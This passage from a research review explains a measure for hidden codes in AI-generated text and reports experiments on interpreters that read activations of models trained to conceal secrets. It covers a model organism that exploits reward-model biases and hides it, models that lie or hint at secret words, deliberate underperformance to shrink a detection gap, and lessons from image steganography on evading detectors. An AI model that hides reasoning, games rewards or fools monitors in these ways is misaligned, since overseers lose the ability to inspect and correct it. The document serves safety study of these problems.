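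The reconstruction score also fits this framework. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors whose errors follow a fixed bell curve, usable information is proportional to the fraction of variance explained. The same algebra works for a reconstructor, so a score of 0.7 measures what the reconstructor can use. A person reading the same text may be able to use much less.

### The steganographic gap

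Probabilities from different language models are hard to compare, partly because they depend on each model's style. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the loss with any score an inspector cares about, such as accuracy. Let *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the best average score a reader can achieve from the background information *X*, and *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) the best score after also seeing a message *Z*. The message's value to that reader is:

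*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y* | *X*) = *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The inspector calculates this for two readers. The receiver may know a code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the difference between what the two gain:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

Dividing by the receiver's gain produces a normalized gap, the share of the message's value that the sentinel can't reach:

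Δ / *I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(sentinel) / *I*(receiver)

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel both judge whether job advertisements are misleading, and each is right 50 percent of the time without the message. With the message, the receiver is right 90 percent of the time and the sentinel 60 percent. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.75.

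The gap depends on starting scores as well as final ones. A sentinel that rises from 30 percent to 70 also gains 40 points, so the gap is zero. The receiver still ends 20 points ahead because it was already that much better at the task.

Cachin's definition is a special case in which the question is whether a message carries a payload. If the receiver always knows the answer and the sentinel has unlimited computing power, the normalized gap is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. At ε = 0.1 bit, the gap is at least 0.81.

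For other questions, the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, whereas classical detection depends on how much that content alters the message. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it records whether the text is misleading, while a long serial number hidden in the wording produces none unless the inspector asks about serial numbers.

### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote step-by-step reasoning for school mathematics problems. The same model then acted as both receiver and sentinel, and had to answer immediately in each role. The receiver was given the original reasoning, and the sentinel a version with some words in a simple cipher.

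| Share of words in cipher | Receiver's gain (points) | Sentinel's gain (points) | Gap (points) | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 50.2 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 58.8 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 58.6 | 15.5 | 43.1 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 1.00 |

The result changed when a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was the sentinel. With no words in cipher, the gap was −19 points, because the reasoning raised the share of problems solved from 15 to 93 percent for the sentinel and from 32 to 91 percent for the receiver. A real code that added fewer than 19 points to the receiver's score could have gone unnoticed.

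The researchers also trained models to use code words while tracking coin flips. When the receiver had four code words, the normalized gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had none of them and 0.29 for one that had two. When the receiver had two code words and the sentinel had neither, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so the number of words a sentinel lacks is a poor guide to how much it will miss.

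A more capable model isn't always a better sentinel. A version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to reason in a cipher could recover a secret from its own reasoning 90 percent of the time. The ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered it 87 percent of the time, but the newer GPT-5 did so only 46 percent of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that models from the same family share patterns that help them decode each other's reasoning. If so, a sentinel from the receiver's family could make a code look public even though a person can't read it.

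This experiment also shows why an inspector should look at both forms of the gap. After more training on the cipher, the receiver recovered the secret only 24 percent of the time and GPT-5 never did. The normalized gap reached its maximum of 1, but the gap in points fell from 44 to 24 because the receiver had become much worse at reading the messages.

The gap should be zero when any capable reader can follow the code. To check this, the researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications in a tone that depended on the applicant's nationality, which also determined the correct decision. The trained model and an ordinary sentinel both predicted the decision from the summary with 88 percent accuracy. The sentinel had started from a lower accuracy and gained twice as much, so the normalized gap was −1. The tone carried information that the summary didn't state, but any capable reader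 could detect it.

The gap narrowed when the sentinel had help, as expected. With more time to reason about the coin-flip messages, it worked out the code words more often. The researchers also trained a small model to rewrite the messages so that the sentinel gained more while the receiver's answers stayed the same. The sentinel's gain rose from 4 points to 48, and the normalized gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

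### The wrong question or the wrong sentinel

The gap measures hidden content only for the question the inspector asks. The cipher in the mathematics experiment leaves digits unchanged. A variant used harder multiple-choice questions and kept the numbers as digits. Putting every word in cipher then produced a gap of only 2.5 points for finding the answer, but 37 points for deciding whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. An inspector who asked only about the answer would have concluded that the reasoning was readable.

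Asking more questions can reduce the set of payloads that go undetected, but no finite list can catch them all. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any such list, a message can have a gap of zero on every listed question and a positive gap on some other question. In their proof, the message hides a random bit that is unrelated to all the listed questions, so it doesn't help answer them.

Another theorem concerns missing background information. Suppose a code word records the exclusive-or of two facts: whether a letter is misleading, and whether the reader is working on an even-numbered day. If the test leaves out the date, even a receiver who knows the code learns nothing, so the gap is zero. Once both readers know the date, the receiver can identify every misleading letter. A model's belief about whether someone is testing it could play the same role as the date, but would be much harder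 for an inspector to supply.

A weak sentinel can cause false alarms. In an example from the paper, the message is a noisy measurement of the right answer, with nothing hidden. A receiver that can set a sensible threshold is right 69 percent of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50 percent of the time, a gap of 19 points. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code. Even then, the gap could come from either deliberate hiding or an accidental difference in what the readers understand.

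The definition also uses each reader's best possible performance, while an experiment measures only the performance its prompts bring out. The measured gap will be too large if the experiment underestimates the sentinel and too small if it underestimates the receiver. A receiver could therefore make the gap look smaller by doing badly on purpose. The researchers think this would be hard to do well, since ignoring the message altogether would look suspicious and the receiver may not know how able the sentinel is. The test will also miss a message that affects behavior only after the test ends.

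### Comparing a reconstructor with an independent reader

Anwar and colleagues apply the gap to reasoning and summaries, not to explanations of activations. A verbalizer's explanation is also a message, so the same comparison should work with the co-trained reconstructor as the receiver and an independent reader as the sentinel. The procedure and numbers below illustrate how this might look.

The reconstructor produces an activation and the reader produces an answer, so comparing them requires a shared task. An inspector can fit a probe that tells honest texts from misleading ones using the subject's original activations, then apply it to the rebuilt activations. The independent reader sees only the explanation and judges whether the text is honest or misleading. If half the texts are misleading, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Suppose the probe is right 85 percent of the time and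 the reader 55 percent. Their gains over guessing are 35 and 5 points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the probe's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.86.

A private code could explain this, but so could a reader that is bad at judging honesty. To find out which, the inspector can write plain descriptions that state whether each text is misleading, and give them to both. If the reader still lags far behind, it is too weak to be a sentinel.

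The probe also has the advantage of having learned from marked examples. Letting the reader study marked explanations makes the comparison fairer, but the reader may then learn the code, so it is worth testing the reader before and after it studies them. If its accuracy on new explanations rises from 55 to 80 percent, the text contains information about deception that its plain meaning doesn't convey.

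Dingeto made this kind of comparison by replacing the co-trained reconstructor with an independent one and comparing their reconstruction scores. The co-trained reconstructor scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher in the standard runs, where private codes formed, and only about 0.003 higher in runs without codes. But a code for a single minor concept would barely change that score, so a direct question about deception is a far more sensitive test.

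A probe on the original activations can also help explain why a reader learns nothing. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that useful information may be missing from an explanation because the activation doesn't contain it, training doesn't reward including it, or the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it. The explanation may also contain the information in a private code.

| Probe on original activation | Probe on rebuilt activation | Reader of the explanation | Likely reason |
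|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The activation lacks the information, or the probe can't extract it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The explanation leaves it out |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | There is a private code, or the reader is too weak |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The explanation conveys it openly |

These checks could show why Bazzani and Mossing's explanations got worse at revealing a book's historical period as training continued. If a probe could still recover the period from the rebuilt activations, the information would have moved into a form that readers don't understand. If it couldn't, the explanations would have dropped the information.

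Individual explanations can also mislead the reader even when there is an average gain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that applies to single cases. Its value is negative when a reader would have predicted better without the signal, so an inspector could use it to find misleading explanations.

### Content that never reaches the explanation

If the verbalizer leaves deception out of the explanation completely, neither the reconstructor nor the reader can get that information from it. The gap is zero, even if the subject's later layers use the information to write something misleading.

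Measuring the gap inside the subject would require a sentinel that reads activations as well as those later layers do but doesn't know their code. Replaying an activation is easy, but building such a sentinel is hard because the weights that let the later layers read activations also contain the code. A simple probe may miss a concept only because its form is complicated, and a powerful probe with enough labeled examples will learn the code.

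Giving the sentinel the features' labels and strengths doesn't solve the problem. Labels usually leave out minor meanings, so many features would show a gap even in a model that hides nothing.

An earlier copy of the subject might work if the hidden meaning appeared late in training. The inspector would pass the current model's activations to the older copy's later layers and check whether those layers' outputs differ between honest and misleading texts. However, the directions that carry information move during training. Dingeto found that the accuracy of probes fitted to small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, and a fitted linear map with an offset restored the probes' accuracy. The older copy would need a similar correction, which might translate the hidden meaning too.

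### Failing to find a message

A gap of zero can mean that neither reader could extract the information that was there. In the loan experiment, the researchers also asked both models to name the applicant's nationality from the summary. The summary helped neither model, although training had made its tone depend on nationality.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a text contains a hidden message and whether a model can recover it. They had three commercial models hide short phrases in 7,200 ordinary-looking replies, and each model then tried to recover the phrases from its own replies. A program that was given each correct phrase also checked whether any of a fixed set of extraction rules could reconstruct it from the text.

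In 168 replies, the program reconstructed a phrase that the model did not recover. In 946 others, the model recovered the phrase even though it did not appear openly and the program found no trace of it. Those replies may have contained the phrase in a form the program didn't check, or the model may have guessed it.

The program's original rules had also missed phrases in 706 replies because the phrases appeared in patterns that the instructions had not specified. Adding rules for those patterns raised the share of Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies with a confirmed message from 42.8 to 71.0 percent, which moved the model from last place to first. To check for coincidental matches, the researchers applied the new rules to 1,500 replies paired with the wrong phrases and found none.

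Whether a message can be recovered also depends heavily on which model reads it. On the same 158 replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 1. On another set of 72 replies, instructions for extracting the hidden symbols raised the number of phrases Claude Haiku recovered from 5 to 57. A sentinel that fails at first may therefore succeed once it is told how to extract the message.

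Because of these differences, a failed search is stronger evidence that a text hides nothing when the reader detects more hidden messages. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a text hides a message. If a reader that detects 157 of 158 such messages finds nothing, the chance drops to about 0.07 percent, but if the reader detects only 19 of 158, the chance drops only to 8.9 percent.

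A model's success at recovering a hidden phrase can also be misleading, because the model may not have read every character. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 replies. Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times, so it seems to have been filling in a likely phrase. But when the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

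The same caution applies to attempts to remove a code. If readers recover fewer messages after a text has been paraphrased, the messages may be gone or just harder to read. If they recover as many as before, the code may have survived. Anthropic has tested Claude's reasoning this way by training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then comparing their performance.

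Anwar and colleagues examined the assumption behind that test by planting six codes in loan summaries, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. A light paraphrase fully removed only one code. A heavier paraphrase weakened the four codes in the formatting and wording but left the two in the meaning almost intact, and it damaged the content of 16 percent of the summaries. Before paraphrasing, a comparison with a sentinel showed a gap of 27 to 52 points for all six codes.

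Part of the largest gap arose because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. When it rewrote them in its own style before using them, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 percent. The researchers could recognize this error because they had planted the code and knew roughly how well a reader without the code should do.

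## Automated explanations tried on models that conceal something

Researchers can recognize an interpreter's mistakes only if they know what it should have found. They therefore train models to have a particular secret and test whether an interpreter reveals it. A model deliberately trained to have a hidden trait is called a model organism. In the main tests of verbalizers, the models had learned to keep a secret from the people they talked to, but not from a tool that reads activations. The tests therefore measure how often interpreters miss a secret that a model conceals only in its replies.

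### An audit of a model with 47 hidden biases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested verbalizers on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier auditing study. Chat models usually learn from a reward model, a second model that scores their responses during training. Reward models make mistakes, and this version of Haiku learned to exploit invented ones. Its developers first trained it on made-up documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

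The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, search the training data or use a verbalizer or a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric. Two of the researchers had adjusted the rubric until Opus's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

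Auditors with a verbalizer but no training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without a verbalizer, they won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response and ran the verbalizer on that response. Some explanations described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

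An inspector with these odds would need 15 to 18 independent audits for a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The inspector would also have to pick out the correct report without a grader who knows the answer. Because the rates come from a model that has a secret, they don't measure how often the same auditor would report a secret in a model that has none.

Verbalizers also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But auditors did better when they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the fake documents. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. When they had only the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and a verbalizer added nothing. In this test, a verbalizer was most useful when auditors had no access to the fake documents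 or were looking in the wrong place.

### Why the sparse autoencoder did not help

The sparse autoencoder read the same layer as the verbalizer, and both were trained on generic text that did not include the fake documents. Auditors using the sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea of reward-model bias.

This is probably because a dictionary learns features that reduce its average error on its training text. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million and accounts for 5 percent of the variance there. A feature for it would improve the overall reconstruction by one part in 20 million, so the dictionary would almost certainly learn a feature for something more common instead. The subject may represent the concept strongly while it writes a recipe, but a better labeler couldn't reveal it, because the dictionary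 has no feature for it.

In the earlier study, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own data, including the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder is mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, it would help little in finding a secret that no document states directly.

The verbalizer's reward is also an average over generic text, but a verbalizer doesn't need a new feature for every concept. This verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the fake paper. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study, which never appeared in the verbalizer's own training text.

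The verbalizer may therefore have been recalling the paper instead of reading it from the activation. Recall alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because verbalizers for another layer, two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Every verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject, so these should have been able to recall the paper too, and the biases gave them a cue to do so.

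The audit also depended on prior knowledge. The researchers read a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An inspector who didn't know the secret would not have that reason to choose the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer two thirds of the way through each model when they tested how explanations improve with training, and this secret did not show up at about that depth.

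### Models that hint at a secret word

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler secret by fine-tuning copies of four open models to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. They ran publicly released verbalizers, which had been trained only on the original models, on every token of 384 conversations. The secret word appeared in the text of only three conversations, but the verbalizers' explanations included it for 14 to 27 percent of tokens, depending on the original model.

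A verbalizer might do this by restating its input. If the model has just written about tides and craters, "moon" is easy to guess. To rule this out, Torrielli and colleagues looked at the user's message and the standard markers that divide a conversation into turns. Both were identical for all three copies of a model.

| Original model | Own secret word, all positions | Own secret word, identical text | Another copy's word, identical text |
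|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

In one case, the researchers compared the verbalizer's explanations of the same token, in a question asking for the secret word, across three copies of Gemma 3 12B. The explanation mentioned facts about the moon for the first copy, associations with "ship" for the second, and snow and ice for the third. A verbalizer that only restated the text would have named the same words for all three, so the differences must have come from the activations.

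Explanations also named the word before the model began to hint at it. For Llama, they did so at 21 percent of positions in the user's message and 15 percent of positions in the reply. Denamganaï argues that reading activations can beat reading a transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open. The user's message meets this condition because it was the same for all three copies, so nobody could tell from it which word a copy was hiding.

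The test was easy in other ways. The fine-tuning concerned a single word with an obvious name, the model needed that word to produce its hints, and the researchers knew which word to count. Bazzani and Mossing ran a harder version on Qwen3-8B, in which a judge model read an explanation and was allowed three guesses at the word.

They found that the best layer to read depends on the secret. For six words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", their standard verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. A verbalizer given activations from 28 layers at once also did better on these words than the standard one did at layer 24.

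The choice of which tokens to explain also matters. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a simple program to make this choice based on each token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belongs to the user's message or the reply. Explaining the 5 percent of tokens it chose produced at least one explanation related to the secret word 95.8 percent as often as explaining every token did. For a random 5 percent, the figure was 59.4 percent.

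An inspector who has the original model can also subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned copy and verbalize the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. Training the verbalizer on such differences improved its results on models left out of its training. The method was less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. It beat a baseline that had no access to the model's internals, but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

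### Explanations of lies

Verbalizers reveal lies less readily than concealed words. Torrielli and colleagues also ran them on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying conversations, and had a judge model decide whether each explanation indicated deception. For Gemma 3 27B, explanations indicated deception at 3.3 percent of positions in lying replies and 0.4 percent in honest ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 4.5 and 0.6 percent.

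Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and each token's explanation is independent. At Gemma's rates, 97 percent of lying replies and 33 percent of honest ones would have at least one explanation that indicates deception. Requiring two would flag 85 percent of the lying replies and only 6 percent of the honest ones. Real explanations aren't independent, since neighboring tokens tend to produce similar ones, so an inspector would need to set the threshold using real conversations.

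Some of these explanations may have restated the input. For Llama, 67.5 percent of the positions where the judge saw deception were in the system message, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and 85.5 percent were in a group of conversations where those instructions told the model to lie. An inspector could have learned about such lies by reading the instructions. The study also used a single judge and one layer per model, and Torrielli and colleagues say a second judge and human reviewers would help test the results.

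Bazzani and Mossing studied lies that the model had not been instructed to tell. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. But the test's results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare verbalizers.

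### Features labeled "deception"

*The Secret Agenda* tested whether automatic labels reveal a lie. It adapted a party game about hidden loyalties so that a secret leader wins by being elected president. Each model read a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds, learned that it was the leader, and had to answer when other players asked which party it was in. All 38 models lied at least once, but each had only 2 to 30 trials, too few to compare models reliably. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the game produces lies to study but doesn't show how often models lie without such encouragement.

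The researchers examined labeled features only in Gemma 2 and Llama models. In Gemma 2, most features with labels about deception stayed inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 such features up and down, and the model generally went on lying about its party. The same procedure, applied to a feature about bananas, did stop the model from mentioning them.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

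One likely explanation is that these features represent deception as a topic. A labeler writes "deception and betrayal" because a feature fires on passages about betrayal, but a good liar avoids mentioning it. In one lie, for example, Gemma 2 claimed to share the other players' commitment to "open governance, transparency". The study shows that searching labels for "deception" is a poor way to detect lying. It doesn't rule out that the features contain signs of lying, because it didn't establish whether some other feature, with an unrelated label, was active during the lies.

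A second experiment used features without relying on their labels. The researchers gave Llama models 149 prompts about trading on inside information and compared the cases where the model made the trade with those where it refused. Plots of the feature activations clearly separated the two groups. But the features that differed most had labels about securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may only reflect that one response contains a trade and the other doesn't. With about 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features would also separate the groups by chance.

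A small 2026 follow-up to the reward-bias audit ran an open copy of the model organism, built on Llama 3.3 70B, on 3,573 pairs of ready-made replies. In each pair, one reply to a prompt concealed the model's aim and the other admitted it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were more active on the concealing replies, even after a strict correction for the number of features tested. The difference disappeared when the analysis averaged feature activity over the whole conversation instead of just the reply.

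Some of these features seem to track wording. One fires on phrases like "As an AI language model", and another on compliments such as "That's an excellent question". When the original Llama, which had no secret, read the same replies, the compliment feature's activation still differed between them by half as much. A third feature separated the replies only in the model organism. It is a better candidate for representing concealment, but the analysis didn't test whether it affects what the model writes.

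### Three reasons for missing a secret

An interpreter may miss a secret because the secret isn't in the layer it reads, because it fails to put the layer's content into words, or because training has hidden that content from it. The experiments give some evidence to distinguish the first two explanations, but almost none about the third.

The clearest case is the sparse autoencoder in the reward-bias audit. Its dictionary had no feature for reward-model bias, but a verbalizer found the idea at the same layer of the same model, so the information was very likely there. Verbalizers might also miss something that a probe would find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe what triggers it, even when other techniques can detect the trigger in its activations.

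The case is less certain for the verbalizers that read the later layer. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders also found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers, which suggests that the concept is absent there, but both tools could have missed it. To check, an inspector could train a probe to detect replies that exploit some of the 47 biases, then test it on replies that exploit the others. If the probe worked on those too, the layer would have to represent something the biases share.

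Bazzani and Mossing describe a failure that looks more like missing information than concealment. They used explanations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B to answer a question wrongly. Accuracy stopped improving early in training, and giving the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier tokens didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Several other methods of reading activations have also failed to improve predictions of this kind, which supports their view, though a better method might still succeed.

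An interpreter may read the wrong token even when the content is known to exist. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations of 50 random tokens from each response, and this suspicion appeared less often in the explanations than in the responses. Explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

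The tests of secret words and lies also show that interpreters miss a lot even when a model hasn't been trained to hide anything from them. Explanations left out the secret word at 73 to 86 percent of positions, and gave no sign of deception at more than 95 percent of positions in lying replies. Similar gaps in another model's explanations would therefore not be evidence of active hiding. The evidence would be stronger if a probe could still read the content while explanations mentioned it much less often than they did for a comparable model that had never been trained against an interpreter.

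The model that writes the explanations can also be the one hiding a feature's meaning. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, found that models told to mislabel features could still get good scores, and that a reviewing model flagged none of their labels in the largest test. The reviewer wasn't told to look for hidden messages, so the result doesn't show how a reviewer that suspected hidden messages would have done.

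## How hiding and detection adapt to each other

The models in those audits had learned to conceal information from people, but their training did not reward them for evading an interpreter. Image steganography has a longer record of hiders and detectors adapting to each other. Since about 2000, researchers have published new ways to hide messages in digital images and tests to detect them, and sometimes the same researchers have done both.

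### From simple embedding to neural detectors

A grayscale picture stores each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The simplest way to hide a message is to overwrite the last binary digit of each number with one bit of the message. This changes a pixel's brightness by at most 1, which nobody can see.

The method leaves a statistical trace, however. Overwriting can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but it never turns 101 into 102. Suppose a picture has 900 pixels with the value 100 and 500 with the value 101. If the payload overwrites all of them, about 700 will end up at each value. Ordinary pictures rarely have such even pairs. According to *Adaptive Fuzzy Logic-Based Steganographic Encryption Framework* (2026), Westfeld and Pfitzmann showed that a chi-square test, a standard check of whether counts match an expected pattern, can use this evenness to detect hidden data. A later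 test, RS analysis (2001), could detect payloads as small as 0.03 bits per pixel, as *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* (2017) reports. That is about a thousand characters in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

Senders can avoid the even pairs by adding or subtracting 1 at random whenever the last digit has to change. Detectors then began to examine the differences between neighboring pixels, which these changes disturb.

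In 2010, a program called HUGO made hiding much harder to detect. It estimates how much each possible change would disturb the statistics that detectors use, and makes the changes that disturb them least. These are mostly in textured or noisy parts of the picture, which are hard to model. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*, which introduced the program, reports that HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as randomly changing pixel values by 1 could, with the same security.

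Detecting HUGO required statistics that it did not preserve. Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues looked for such statistics in *Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (2011), and Fridrich and Kodovský generalized the search in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (2012). Their method filters out most of a picture's content to leave the noise, then records how often different combinations of neighboring noise values occur. It repeats this with many filters, and a program learns from examples which of the resulting statistics reveal a payload.

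Neural networks came close to this method in 2015 and later overtook it. One of the best in 2018 was SRNet, which learns its own filters. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, reports SRNet's results against HILL, a hiding method from 2014 that also adapts to the picture. At 0.1 bits per pixel, SRNet was wrong 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. RS analysis could already detect simple embedding at less than a third of that payload. The comparison is rough because the pictures differed, but it suggests that hiding improved at least as fast as detection. SRNet had also trained on the same kind of pictures and the same hiding method, which lowered its error rate.

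### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar pictures

Outside the laboratory, an inspector usually doesn't know which camera took a picture or what software processed it. A detector trained on one source of pictures often fails on another, a problem known as cover-source mismatch. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on the problem. In one study it describes, changing the capture device raised a detector's error rate from 15 percent to the level of random guessing.

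The effect is so large because a payload changes a picture very little, while two cameras can produce quite different noise. Suppose a detector scores one camera's innocent pictures 0 on average and its pictures with a payload 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. With a threshold of 0.5, it misclassifies about 2 percent of the pictures. If the noise from a second camera raises every score by 1, the detector wrongly flags 98 percent of innocent pictures. It also flags nearly all those with a payload, so it is wrong 49 percent of the time if the two kinds are equally common. The payload still adds 1 to the score, and a threshold of 1.5 would restore the original accuracy, but the inspector can choose it only after seeing the scores of innocent pictures from the second camera.

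A detector can fail similarly on a hiding method it was not trained on. *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) reports results for a network trained to detect the method WOW at 0.4 bits per pixel. The network's error rate was 7.6 percent on WOW, 14.8 percent on S-UNIWARD and 33.0 percent on HILL. Some of the increase is probably because HILL is hard to detect even for a network trained on it. Mallet and colleagues recommend subtracting the error of a network trained on the method being tested. They call the remaining error, which is due to the mismatch, the "regret".

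Interpreters face both problems. Researchers develop tests on model organisms, whose secrets came from a training method the researchers chose. Those tests may fail on a model that acquired its hidden content in another way, just as the network trained on WOW detected HILL poorly. The network did better when it was trained on a hard-to-detect method and tested on an easier one, so developing interpreters on the model organisms that are hardest to catch may help.

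In image steganalysis, an inspector who faces pictures from different sources can train a separate detector for each source and pick the right one for each picture, train one detector on many sources, or adjust a detector to the new source. In the results Mallet and colleagues collected, training on many sources worked best overall, and a few carefully chosen sources worked better than a huge number gathered blindly. For interpreters, this would mean checking for false alarms on a varied set of models that nobody has trained to hide anything. Chaumont suggests that a detector may ultimately need to recognize unfamiliar pictures and decline to judge them. An interpreter could do the same when a subject's activations look unlike any it has processed before.

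### Who moves last

Whichever side makes the last change has an advantage, and Chaumont distinguishes two situations. When a fixed detector monitors messages as people send them, senders can still change their methods. When investigators have seized a collection of pictures, the sender can no longer change anything, but investigators can adapt their detector to those pictures, even without knowing which ones contain a payload.

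A sender with a copy of the detector can prepare by training a hiding program and a detector against each other. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that this helps less if the warden has a different detector.

A subject model that is still training against a fixed interpreter has the advantage, like the sender in the first situation, because each update can respond to the interpreter's latest output. Once training stops, the advantage shifts to researchers, as with the seized pictures, because the model's weights stay the same while they try new interpreters on it. Researchers were still doing this in 2026 with Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The next version of the model regains the advantage if the developer trains it to satisfy the new interpreter. Trying new interpreters later also helps little if the model does harm before anyone inspects it.

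### A model adapts only if training rewards it

People who hide messages in pictures want to escape detection, whereas training changes a language model's weights to lower a loss or raise a reward. If that loss or reward doesn't depend on an interpreter's output, training doesn't push the model toward content the interpreter would miss. Second meanings can still form by accident, and a verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a private code because it improves reconstruction, but neither process favors meanings for being hard to interpret.

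In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) cite evidence that training models against a detector can produce models it no longer catches. They give three possible explanations for why nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a commercial model: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their written reasoning, models have too little control over what they write while reasoning, and hiding reasoning is hard to learn.

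A developer can create some of this pressure without adding the verdict to the reward. Suppose 100 training runs produce 10 models that hide something, and an interpreter detects 8 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 8, the share of models that hide something falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent (2 of 92), but the interpreter can't detect either of the two that remain. A different interpreter that detects 80 percent of such models, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would still have an 80 percent chance of detecting each.

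Unlike a prison warden, the developer can therefore keep an interpreter out of training altogether. The interpreter's output must not be used to choose between training runs or to compute the reward. If the developer keeps changing the training until this interpreter stops raising alarms, the absence of alarms becomes weaker evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

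How much a model could gain from hiding depends on what it has to do with the hidden content. In a 2026 NeurIPS workshop paper, Schulz and colleagues compared three skills. In hidden messaging, a model conceals given values inside ordinary text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an illegible format, without trying to make the text look innocent. Hidden reasoning combines the two: the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another.

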